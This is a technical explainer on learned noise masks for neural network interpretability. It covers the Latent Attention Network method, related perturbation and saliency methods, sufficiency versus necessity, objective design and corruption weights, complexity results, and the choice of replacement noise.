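# Explaining neural network decisions with learned noise masks

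## What a noise mask is and what it measures

A noise mask is a tool for finding out which parts of an input a trained neural network relies on. It gives each part, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a document, a number between 0 and 1. This number is the share of the part that noise can replace while the network's output stays roughly the same. A part that noise can replace completely gets a 1, and a part that has to stay gets a 0. The usual reading is that the network used the parts with a 0. *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks* (Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues, 2017) presents the method under the name Latent Attention Network (LAN).

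The method treats the network under study, called the target network, as a fixed function. In Grimm and colleagues' first experiment, this network is a trained digit classifier whose weights no longer change. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values, and its output is ten probabilities, one per digit. The method needs only queries and gradients. A query feeds in any image, natural or altered, and returns the ten probabilities. The gradients measure how steeply a chosen output rises or falls as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Grimm and colleagues call the target network a black box because they need nothing else from it. This use of the term is somewhat loose, since a company that sells access to a model over the web normally allows queries but not gradients.

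### Older ways of asking what a network relies on

An older method, sensitivity analysis, estimates how much each input variable contributes to a network's decisions. Grimm and colleagues trace it to a 1991 paper by Garson and mention two known weaknesses: it can fail when the inputs depend heavily on one another, and it handles only ordered, numerical inputs. The first is a problem for photographs, where neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble each other.

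The gradient map requires the least computation of any tool for explaining an image network's decisions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight measures how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the class score at that image. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the channel values), and a single backward pass through the network produces all of it. A small change to a pixel that is bright on the map would change the score a lot.

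Gradient maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues turned theirs into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner got 29.9%, but its system was trained on location labels, which theirs did not use. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raise a more basic problem. If a classifier is linear, the gradient for a class depends only on the classifier and not on the image, so the "robin" map is identical for a photo of a robin and a photo of a truck. They think the problem is smaller but still present in deep networks, and they show gradient maps with strong responses in irrelevant regions.

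Occlusion covers parts of an image and doesn't use gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" when the ball was still in view. In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the text on the car. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

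Occlusion is slow because the network must run once for each position of the square. Like gradient maps, it also fails under what Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call saturation. Once the evidence in an input has raised the output to its maximum, removing a little of that evidence doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Both methods therefore score the evidence as unimportant.

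*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that saturation also occurs in Inception, a widely used image classifier. For most images, the scores flattened out by the time the pixels reached a fifth of their full intensity. The scores before the final step, which converts them into probabilities, saturated too, as did the intermediate layers, so that step alone doesn't explain the effect. The paper's hypothesis is that gradients flatten only after a network has learned a feature well. If so, better training would not help.

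### Selective replaceability

Grimm and colleagues came to the problem from networks with an attention mechanism, a component that computes weights and uses them to combine parts of the input or of the network's hidden states. When such a component filters the input, reasonable noise can stand in for whatever it filters out and the output will hardly change. Grimm and colleagues call this property "selective replaceability", and their main idea is that one can test for it in a network that has no attention mechanism at all. If a classifier ignores the sky in a photograph, then a different sky, or a piece of somebody's kitchen, should do just as well. (Whether a network that passes this test thereby has a kind of attention is a separate claim.)

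The test works by blending. Let $x$ be the input, $\eta$ a sample of noise of the same shape, and $A(x)$ the mask. The corrupted input is

$$\tilde{x} = A(x)\cdot\eta + (1-A(x))\cdot x$$

with every operation done separately for each component. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the noise has 0.2 at the same place. With a mask value of 0 the pixel stays at 0.8, and with a mask value of 1 it becomes 0.2. With 0.25 it becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The target network then processes the corrupted input, and the mask is a good one if its values are high on average while the output has barely moved.

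Optimisation finds the mask, which sets where to corrupt the input and how much. The experimenter chooses the kind of noise, along with the training objective's measure of output change and the weight of that change relative to corruption. For a classifier of news articles, Grimm and colleagues set word counts to zero, effectively deleting words. For images, they pasted in pixels from other training images drawn at random. A mask value of 1 therefore means that *this* noise can replace the part, and the same pixel might get a different value with another kind of noise.

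A noise mask differs from occlusion mainly in that it corrupts the whole input at once, by different amounts in different places. Occlusion removes one patch at a time and leaves the rest intact, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing two patches together.

Grimm and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first method of its kind for an arbitrary architecture. That seems too strong, because earlier that year Fong and Vedaldi had published a mask with values between 0 and 1 that blends an image with Gaussian noise or a flat colour, or blurs it. Their method also uses only queries and gradients. The LAN paper adds noise taken from the training data and a second network that produces a mask for any input in one pass.

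The LAN paper, by Grimm and colleagues, is an arXiv preprint. Its current version has a header from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, but the conference's list of that year's papers (ICLR, 2018) does not include it, and the citation that co-author David Abel posts for it lists only the preprint.

### Which way the numbers run

People often confuse whether a high mask value means important or irrelevant. In the blending formula above, 1 means fully replaced, so a high value marks an *irrelevant* part. "Noise mask" always has this sense. Importance is one minus the noise mask, which measures how much of a part has to stay for the output to stay the same.

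Fong and Vedaldi use the opposite convention. Their mask multiplies the original image, so a value of 1 means "keep this pixel", and readers have to subtract its values from 1 before comparing them with a LAN's. Grimm and colleagues print the important regions of their masks in warm colours, so the brightest spots in their figures have the lowest mask values.

### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

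"The part the network relies on" can mean two different things, as a simple detector shows. The detector takes two pixels as input and fires if either is on. In this example, both pixels are on, and replacing a pixel turns it off.

| Noise mask (left, right) | What the detector receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | on, on | fires |
| 1, 0 | off, on | fires |
| 0, 1 | on, off | fires |
| 1, 1 | off, off | silent |

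A part of the input is *sufficient* if the output stays the same when noise replaces everything else. It is *necessary* if the output changes when noise replaces that part and everything else stays. The left and right pixels are each sufficient, because either one sets off the detector on its own. Neither is necessary by itself, but the pair is, because the detector stops firing only when noise replaces both.

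The two definitions are linked, since a set of parts is necessary exactly when the parts outside it are not sufficient. But the smallest sufficient set and the smallest necessary set can differ. For a detector that fires when either of two pixels is on, the smallest sufficient set has one pixel and the smallest necessary set has two. For a detector that fires only when both are on, the sizes are reversed, because preserving the output requires keeping both pixels, while removing either one eliminates it. Occlusion works for the second detector but fails for the first.

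Shrikumar and colleagues use nearly the same example to explain saturation. Their toy network behaves like min(1, a + b), with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero for both. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference in which both inputs are 0 and divides the difference in output between the two inputs, so each gets a credit of one half. These credits are more informative than two zeros, but they don't show that either input alone would have been enough.

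In photographs, the smallest region that is enough for a classification can be much smaller than the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal show this in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) with a picture of several seals. A tiny patch with part of one seal's face and its whiskers is enough for the classifier to label it "seal" with over 90% confidence, though even a person would struggle to recognise it. The region that has to be removed is much larger, because it must include the evidence from all the seals. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with a picture of several dogs, where keeping any one of them may be enough for the right label.

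These papers address the same two questions under different names. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) also addresses them, and adds that answering either one requires replacement values for the removed parts of the input.

| Work | What is enough to keep? | What must go to change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | preservation game | deletion game |
| Dabkowski and Gal | smallest sufficient region | smallest destroying region |
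| *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* | smallest supporting region | smallest deletion region |
| *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* | smallest evidential region | smallest susceptive region |

Researchers are still working on the definitions. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) extends them from single inputs to regions. Its method looks for a region of inputs and a region of outputs (for example, scores of at least 0.5) such that, with high probability, an input lies in the first exactly when its output lies in the second. The input region must have a simple geometric shape, because the set of all inputs that produce such scores would satisfy the condition trivially but be too complicated to interpret.

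### The question a basic noise mask answers

The basic LAN method of Grimm and colleagues replaces as much of the input with noise as it can while keeping the network's output the same, so the part that remains was sufficient for that output. Fong and Vedaldi describe both this approach and deletion, which looks for the smallest part whose removal lowers the network's score. Their main method uses deletion, so one of their masks and a LAN mask for the same photograph can differ without either being wrong.

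On the two-pixel detector, the basic method keeps one pixel and replaces the other. Nothing in the objective favours left over right, so the choice depends on arbitrary details of the optimisation, such as its starting point. With the smooth version, min(1, a + b), even more masks tie. If the replacement is "off", the output stays at 1 as long as the two mask values add up to no more than 1. A mask of (1, 0) is then as good as (0, 1), and so is (0.5, 0.5), which would show both pixels as half important. An importance of zero therefore means only that the part was dispensable given what the mask kept, and the network may still respond to that part when the kept part is missing.

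The literature does not carefully distinguish the necessary parts of an input from the sufficient ones. Grimm and colleagues say their mask picks out the components "critical to producing the output", and treat these as the same components that noise cannot replace. The two-pixel detector is a counterexample, because the mask keeps a pixel that is not critical. Fong and Vedaldi make the opposite mistake when they call the dog's face and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts". They found these parts by deletion, which is a method for finding necessary parts.

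Testing for sufficiency is enough for some purposes. When Grimm and colleagues built a deliberately faulty tank detector, the mask kept the clouds and let noise replace the tank, which exposed the fault by showing that the detector could recognize the image without the tank. The objective needs another term when the necessary part of the image matters too. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* notes that its own objective favours the smallest sufficient region because it penalizes larger masks, and adds a classification loss on the part of the image outside the mask. Dabkowski and Gal also want a single region that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, which in the seal picture means covering every seal.

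## Writing the objective and training a mask

A computer can search for a good mask only if a single number scores every candidate. With $a$ for the noise mask, the blending formula is $\tilde{x} = a\cdot\eta + (1-a)\cdot x$, and Grimm and colleagues score a mask on one input $x$ by the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(F(\tilde{x}),F(x))\right]-\beta\,\bar{a}$$

Here $F$ is the target network, $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are, $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the mask values, and $\mathbb{E}_{\eta}$ is an average over draws of the replacement noise. The experimenter chooses the corruption weight β, a positive number. Training minimizes the loss. The first term rises as the output moves away from the original, and the second lowers the loss as the mask replaces more.

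For $L$, Grimm and colleagues usually take the loss that the target network was trained on. For a classifier this is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k F(x)_k \log F(\tilde{x})_k$, where $k$ runs over the classes. The loss compares $F(\tilde{x})$ with $F(x)$ rather than with the true label, so a mask can explain a wrong answer as well as a right one. Cross-entropy isn't zero when the two outputs agree, unless the network is completely certain. The remaining amount doesn't depend on the mask, so it doesn't affect which mask is best, but it must be subtracted before the first term can be read as "output change".

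### The training loop

One training step goes as follows.

1. Take an input $x$ and compute the target network's output $F(x)$.
2. Get the current mask $a$, either from a mask network or from a table of trainable numbers that belongs to this input alone. A sigmoid function (a smooth squashing function) keeps every value between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a sample of replacement noise $\eta$.
4. Mix $x$ and $\eta$ according to the mask to get $\tilde{x}$.
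5. Run the target network on $\tilde{x}$, with its weights fixed.
6. Compare $F(\tilde{x})$ with $F(x)$, and subtract β times the mean of the mask.
7. Send the gradient of this loss back through the target network to the mask, and adjust the mask or the mask network slightly.

Each step draws new noise, so over thousands of steps the mask has to work for the noise in general rather than for one sample. Grimm and colleagues make the adjustments with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

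With $d$ components in the input, the gradient for the mask value $a_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,(\eta_i - x_i)\right]-\frac{\beta}{d}$$

The first part is the sensitivity of the loss to component $i$, multiplied by the distance between the noise and the original value. If the noise equals the original, as when a black background pixel gets black noise, this part is zero and the mask value rises to 1. It is also zero for every component when the mask replaces nothing, because the two outputs are then identical. A mask that starts at zero therefore rises at the same rate everywhere at first, and the important components stand out only once the noise starts to change the output.

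### A linear network worked by hand

For a linear network the best mask has a formula. Let $F(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, let $L$ be the squared difference, and let the noise be independent across components with variance $s^2$ and a mean equal to $x$. Replacing a share $a_i$ of component $i$ then moves the output by $w_i a_i(\eta_i-x_i)$. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves the loss

$$\sum_i w_i^2 s^2 a_i^2-\frac{\beta}{d}\sum_i a_i$$

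Setting the derivative for each $a_i$ to zero, and capping the result at 1, gives

$$a_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\beta}{2d\,w_i^2 s^2}\right)$$

The table applies this to four inputs with $s = 1$.

| Weight of the input | Mask at β = 1 | Mask at β = 4 | Mask at β = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Mean of the mask* | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1 |
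| *Expected squared output change* | 0.08 | 0.56 | 5.25 |

The inputs have the same order in every column, apart from ties at 1, but their importance values differ. The input with weight 0.5 has an importance of 0.5 at β = 1 and 0 at β = 4, although neither the network nor the input has changed. A pixel's importance value therefore means very little unless β is also given.

The formula also shows why β doesn't carry over from one problem to another. Multiplying the network's output by ten requires a β a hundred times larger to give the same mask. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples $d$, which cuts the reward for replacing any one pixel to a quarter.

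Without the assumption that $x$ is the mean of the noise, the loss gains the term $\left(\sum_i w_i a_i(\mu_i-x_i)\right)^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the noise, and errors inside this sum can cancel. Suppose two inputs both equal 1, their weights are 1 and −1, and the replacement value is always 0. The output is 0 before and after replacement, so the best mask replaces both inputs completely, even though the network responds to each of them. The mask correctly identifies what suffices for the output, but it is a poor guide to what the network computes.

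### The corruption weight as a price

β is a price, in that it states how much output change the mask may cause in exchange for more replacement. With cross-entropy the unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. At β = 5, replacing another tenth of the image is worth 0.5 nats. For a classifier that was nearly certain, this is about the change from a probability of 1 to one of 0.61. On a digit image of 784 pixels, a single pixel is worth 0.006 nats.

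If the price is high enough, the best answer is to replace everything. Say a classifier with ten classes falls back to pure guessing when it sees only noise. The output change is then $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, and full replacement scores 2.3 − β. Keeping everything scores 0, so full replacement is already better at any β above 2.3. It still has to beat the partial masks, though. Suppose a good one replaces 80% of the image at a cost of 0.1 nats:

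- At β = 5, the partial mask scores 0.1 − 4 = −3.9 and full replacement scores −2.7, so the partial mask wins.
- At β = 12, they score −9.5 and −9.7, and the useless mask wins.

The switch happens at β = 11, where the reward for losing the last fifth of the image equals the 2.2-nat penalty for losing it.

This threshold depends on the type of noise. When whole training images serve as noise, a fully corrupted input is a picture of something else, and the classifier may give the original class a very low probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 in nine draws out of ten, the average loss under full replacement is at least 8.3 nats rather than 2.3.

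A sweep over β shows where this happens. One trains masks at β = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and records the mean of the mask and the output change separately, because the combined loss doesn't show either one. In the linear example, the inputs reach full replacement one after another, at β = 2, 8 and 32, and this order ranks their importance. In a deep network, the mean can instead jump to 1 and the output change to its maximum, and masks trained at β values above the jump are useless. Grimm and colleagues show both extremes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A low β marks nearly everything as important, and a high β corrupts the image so heavily that no mask can preserve the output.

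### Settings in the 2017 experiments

Grimm and colleagues use small, fully connected mask networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

| Experiment | What produces the mask | Steps | β | Replacement noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated MNIST (small digits at random positions) | network with layers of 100 and 784 units | 100,000 | 5 | bootstrapped |
| CIFAR-10 | network with layers of 500, 500, 500 and 1,024 units | 250,000 | 5 or 7 | bootstrapped |
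| 20 Newsgroups (articles on twenty topics) | network with layers of 100 and 1,000 units, then one unit per word of the vocabulary | 100,000 | 50 | constant, 0 |
| CIFAR-10, per input | one trainable mask | 10,000 | 50 | bootstrapped |
| 20 Newsgroups, per input | one trainable mask | 10,000 | 50 | bootstrapped |
| ImageNet, per input | one trainable mask | not given | several | uniform random colours |
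| Tank detector, per input | one trainable mask | not given | 1 | bootstrapped |

The appendix gives two values of β for the CIFAR-10 mask network, 5.0 in one paragraph and 7.0 two paragraphs later. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both. The network outputs 1,024 values, one for each pixel, and all three colour channels share that pixel's value.

The value of 50 for news articles probably has a weaker effect than the 5 for digits, because an article uses only a small part of the vocabulary, and setting the count of an absent word to zero changes nothing. If an article contains 100 different words out of 20,000, those words make up half a percent of the mask, and deleting all of them changes the mask's term in the objective by only 0.25 nats.

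That argument doesn't work for the per-input masks on CIFAR-10, where β is also 50. Taken literally, the formula lowers the objective by 50 nats for full replacement. The other term would outweigh this only if the classifier gave the original class a probability of around 2 × 10⁻²² on a typical corrupted image. Yet the printed masks follow the cars and animals fairly closely. Perhaps the optimisation stopped at a good solution short of the true minimum, or perhaps the code scaled one of the two terms differently from the formula. Either way, sweeping β is safer than copying the value of 50.

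### Deletion, and masks that fool the network

Fong and Vedaldi write deletion as an objective for the score $f_c$ of a class $c$. With their mask converted to a noise mask, it is to minimise

$$\lambda\sum_i a_i+f_c(\tilde{x})$$

In the LAN objective, a higher mask mean lowers the loss, whereas here every replaced pixel raises the loss and damaging the output lowers it. The alternative, the preservation game, minimises $\lambda\sum_i(1-a_i)-f_c(\tilde{x})$. This is the LAN objective with λ = β/d, except that it measures the output differently.

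Deletion can fail because neural networks are easy to fool with unnatural patterns. Optimising a mask to lower the network's score produces such patterns before it locates the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask has structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it leaves a pole visible and adds sharp artefacts to the sky. Both masks lower the score without showing what the network normally uses. The problem is worse when the mask replaces pixels with flat colours or random noise than when it blurs them, because hard edges are then easier to create.

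Their remedy has several parts. The mask lives on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, which the program enlarges eightfold and blurs, so it can't draw fine detail. Random shifts of a few pixels during training prevent it from relying on exact positions. And the loss gains a smoothness term:

$$\lambda_1\sum_i a_i+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla a(u)\|^{3}+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f_c(\tilde{x}_{\tau})\right]$$

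The middle sum adds up how steeply the mask changes from each cell to its neighbours, and $\tau$ is the random shift. The standard settings are 300 steps of Adam with λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. The mask starts as a small circle in the centre that already suppresses nearly all of the score.

To test whether the masks still depended on fine structure, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, converted them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores fell quickly whether the masked regions were blurred, replaced with noise or replaced with a flat colour, although the optimisation had used only blur. This is good evidence that the regions matter to the network. The method does badly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness penalties.

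The LAN loss is probably less prone to these artefacts because it favours an unchanged output under noise that differs at every step, so a pattern that works only with one particular background would not keep the loss low. However, it has no smoothness term to discourage scattered pixels.

*NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) adds a smoothness term to a preservation objective. It trains a mask for a single image on a frozen network, with black as the replacement, and penalises the mask's second derivative. The penalty is therefore zero for a steady fade from kept to replaced, but not for kinks or isolated dots. The method has three weights to tune instead of one, and the evidence for its results consists of visual comparisons with other methods. The printed algorithm also has an error in its sparsity term. The text defines this term as pushing the raw mask parameters towards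 −20, where the sigmoid is practically zero, but the algorithm pushes them towards 0, where the sigmoid is one half. Implementing the algorithm as printed would therefore pull the mask towards a uniform grey.

### Fixing the area instead of the price

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the weighted sum. They argue that network response, mask area and smoothness are "not commensurate", so different weights produce different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. The linear example above supports their argument. Instead of using a weighted sum, they fix the area the mask keeps, for example at 10% of the image, and look for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score.

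Fong and colleagues enforce the mask's area by sorting its importance values and comparing them with a template. For example, if the mask should keep one of four pixels and the values are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and the template is 0, 0, 0, 1. The penalty is the sum of squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15. It pushes the mask towards the right size and also towards plain zeros and ones. The penalty also has a weight, but this one needs no balancing because it only has to be large enough for the constraint to hold. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during training.

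To make the mask smooth, the method draws a soft-edged disc for each cell of a coarse grid and gives every pixel the largest value from any disc. Taking the maximum limits how fast the edges can change but lets a kept cell stay at full strength, whereas ordinary blurring would leave small regions half-kept.

They then repeat the optimisation for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and report the smallest that scores at least as high as the untouched image. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% already scores higher than keeping all of it. The method accepts such an increase, whereas the LAN loss penalises changes to the output in either direction. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks up to the chosen area never scored lower than smaller ones on VGG16.

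Fixing the area can also find masks that no value of β can. In the example with the 80% mask, raising β past 11 makes the best mask jump from 80% replaced to 100%. A mask that replaces 90% might be informative, but if its prediction loss exceeds 1.2 nats, no β makes it the best. However, fixing the area takes more computation, because training at six areas for 1,600 steps each takes 9,600 steps per image.

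Fong and colleagues also used the sorted penalty to select channels in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier. For one image, they found that 25 of the layer's 528 channels were enough to restore the full class score.

### The objective as data compression

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, reach nearly the same objective from information theory. In lossy compression, the rate is the length of the description and the distortion is the error after decoding. Here the description is the set $S$ of components that the explanation keeps. Random values $n$ fill in the rest to make an input $y$, and the distortion is the expected change in the score:

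$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(F(x)-F(y)\right)^2\right],\qquad R(\epsilon)=\min\{|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\}$$

The function $R(\epsilon)$ is the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within $\epsilon$. This makes the idea of a smallest sufficient part exact by specifying the tolerance and the kind of noise.

Searching through sets of components is impractical, so Macdonald and colleagues give each component an importance $s_i$ between 0 and 1, mix $y = s\cdot x+(1-s)\cdot n$, and minimise $D(s)+\lambda\sum_i s_i$. The mixing rule is the LAN rule with $s = 1-a$. Since $\sum_i s_i = d-d\,\bar{a}$, the objective is, up to a constant, the LAN objective with half the squared error as its loss and β = λd. They set λ = 0.5 for digit images, which corresponds to β = 392. This β is so large because they compute the loss from the network's score before it is converted into a probability,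 so the loss is not in nats.

They also calculate the distortion, whereas Grimm and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The calculation passes a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. This avoids the randomness of sampling, but it is an approximation and needs access to the network's weights.

To compare methods, Macdonald and colleagues started with random images, restored the original pixels in each method's order of importance, and measured how fast the score recovered. On digits, the score recovered fastest with their method. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, their method led when few pixels had been restored, but not over the whole range. The test used only 50 images per dataset. It also measures almost exactly what their method optimises, so some advantage was to be expected. *A Rate-Distortion Framework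 for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model, with examples from audio and simulations of urban environments.

### Why no method can promise the smallest mask

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient part of an input, for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A set of inputs is δ-relevant if the classifier gives its original answer with probability at least δ when coin flips replace all the other inputs. Deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP.

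The problem is hard for two reasons. First, checking a single set exactly means counting over all possible coin flips. Sampling mostly removes this difficulty. About 920 samples are enough to distinguish a set that works 90% of the time from one that works less than 80% of the time, with a 1% chance of error. Second, there are many candidate sets, around 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels, and sampling doesn't reduce that number.

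Even approximating the smallest set is hard, though an approximation would be good enough for most purposes. Keeping all $d$ inputs gives a set at most $d$ times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, unless P = NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a classifier. Take a formula with ten yes-or-no variables, and ask whether any assignment makes it true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Now build a classifier with two groups of inputs:

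- The first group has seven copies of each variable, 70 inputs in all. A variable counts as "yes" only if all seven copies are "yes".
- The second group is a block of 10,001 further inputs.

The classifier answers "yes" if the formula is true or if the entire block is "yes". The input to explain has "yes" everywhere.

If some assignment makes the formula true, a set with at most 70 members is enough. It keeps all the copies of the variables that must be "yes" and leaves the others to the coin flips. Each of the others comes out "yes" with probability only 1/128, so the formula is true in over 90% of draws. If no assignment works, only the block can produce a "yes", and with δ = 0.9 the set must keep all 10,001 of the block's inputs. The smallest set has either at most 70 members or exactly 10,001, so an algorithm that could estimate its size even crudely would solve the puzzle.

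Networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero) can reproduce such logic circuits, so the result also applies to these networks. In the journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues extend the theorem to every δ strictly between 0 and 1 and say that it applies to practical methods such as Fong and Vedaldi's.

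That conclusion holds for any guarantee of minimality, but it doesn't show that these methods fail on ordinary photographs. The proof concerns the worst case, and its classifier encodes a logic problem and isn't one that anyone would train to recognise images. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2019 preprint, noting that people regularly solve other problems that are hard in the worst case. The theorem also assumes coin-flip noise, and its extension to the noise used in other explanation methods is partly conjecture.

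Simpler classifiers are easier to explain. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the complexity of the question drops from NP^PP to NP for decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives efficient algorithms for several families of classifiers, including decision trees. These algorithms find locally minimal sets, meaning no single member can be removed, but such a set can still be far larger than the smallest one.

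Gradient training has no comparable guarantee for deep networks. It stops where small changes to the mask no longer lower the loss, so it may miss a much smaller mask that would also work. The size of a trained mask is therefore an upper bound on the size needed. If a mask keeps 12% of a photograph and the output stays nearly the same under fresh noise, then 12% is enough, but 3% might have been too.

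Even the upper bound needs checking, because the definition concerns whole pixels and a trained mask contains fractions. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 still lets half of its signal through. In the linear example at β = 4, rounding the 0.5 up to 1 quadruples that input's contribution to the expected output change, from 0.25 to 1. So one should round the mask first and then measure the output change on new noise, which takes only a few hundred runs of the network. Training from several starting points and keeping the smallest mask that passes can tighten the bound. If one network gets a larger mask than another, the optimiser may only have done worse on it.

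## Choosing what replaces the input

A noise mask shows which parts of an input can be replaced with noise, so its meaning depends on the noise used. Grimm and colleagues recommend noise that resembles the inputs the target network is meant to receive. They argue that importance is relative to the variation the noise produces, and that real photographs make up a tiny share of all possible pixel grids. By this reasoning, a randomly drawn photograph is better noise than a grid of randomly coloured pixels, which almost never looks like a photograph. They present this as a suspicion and don't compare masks made for the same image with different kinds of noise. Later experiments mostly support their recommendation, although realistic replacements have problems of their own.

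### Constant values

The simplest replacement is a constant, such as black, grey or a word count of 0. It needs no sampling, so the training loss doesn't fluctuate from draw to draw. A constant makes most sense when it represents the absence of anything, which black doesn't do in a colour photograph. Grimm and colleagues suggest using a constant for word counts and for images whose pixels are only on or off.

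Replacing masked parts of the input with a constant fails when a part already equals that constant. Masking that part doesn't change the input, so the part always looks irrelevant. For example, if the constant is black, the explanation for an image of a black cat on a white sofa would highlight mostly the sofa.

The same thing happened with the 18,821 articles of 20 Newsgroups, where the mask replaces word counts with 0. An article about Apple computers is recognisable partly because words like "jesus" are missing from it. But a missing word already has a count of 0, so the mask can't mark its absence as important. Grimm and colleagues say this is why words from other topics don't appear in their results, and add that constant noise made the masks look better.

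Constant noise doesn't explain why their results also give high importance to words that are absent from the article. For one article on Apple hardware, the fifteen most important words include "mac", "drive" and "computer", but only five of the fifteen occur in the article. "Controller", "memory" and "boot" are among those that don't. For an article from a Christian discussion group, four of the fifteen occur in the text. Under the objective, all the absent words should have an importance of zero. Grimm and colleagues suspect that their mask network was too small for such a large vocabulary. If so, these lists describe the topic at least as much as the article.

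The masks optimised for single articles used bootstrapped noise, and in both printed examples twelve of the top fifteen words occur in the article. For an article about video cards, the other three are "bike", "time" and "sale". The dataset has a motorcycle group and a for-sale group, so copying a count of "bike" from another article would add evidence for the wrong topic, and the mask has to keep that count at zero. This is expected with bootstrapped noise, but two examples are weak evidence, and these masks also differ from the earlier ones in having no mask network.

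Replacing inputs with constants also allows errors to cancel. In the earlier example of $F = x_1 - x_2$, the best mask at $x = (1, 1)$ replaces both inputs with 0, although replacing either one alone changes the output by 1.

Random noise makes this less likely. If the replacements are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected squared change in the output is 1/3 for replacing one input and 1/6 for replacing both. Replacing both still changes the output less, but the change is no longer zero. At β = 0.1, with squared error as the loss, the best mask value is 0.3 for each input, which is an importance of 0.7.

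Bootstrapped noise can make the two inputs cancel again. If they are equal in every training example, any example drawn as noise also gives an output of 0, and the mask again replaces both. This answer is easier to defend because $F$ never changes on real data, but it still does not show what happens when the network receives an input in which the two differ.

### Random pixels, blur and Gaussian noise

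Uniform random pixels solve the problem of the black cat, since no part of the image can match the noise for long. But neighbouring pixels in the noise are unrelated, which is almost never true of a photograph. Grimm and colleagues used random pixels for ImageNet, where the masks showed much richer contours than on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to larger images and a thousand classes instead of ten, but their switch from bootstrapped noise to random pixels could also be part of the explanation. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang and colleagues found that random replacement gave masks with lines away from the object, while blur gave small stray patches.

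Blur keeps the colours and rough layout and creates no hard edges, but it also leaves a lot of information in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) heavily blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. As with a constant, blur leaves some regions unchanged. A clear sky looks the same after blurring, so it always seems irrelevant. Blur is a reasonable choice for testing whether a network relies on fine detail, but a poor one for testing whether it relies on an object at all.

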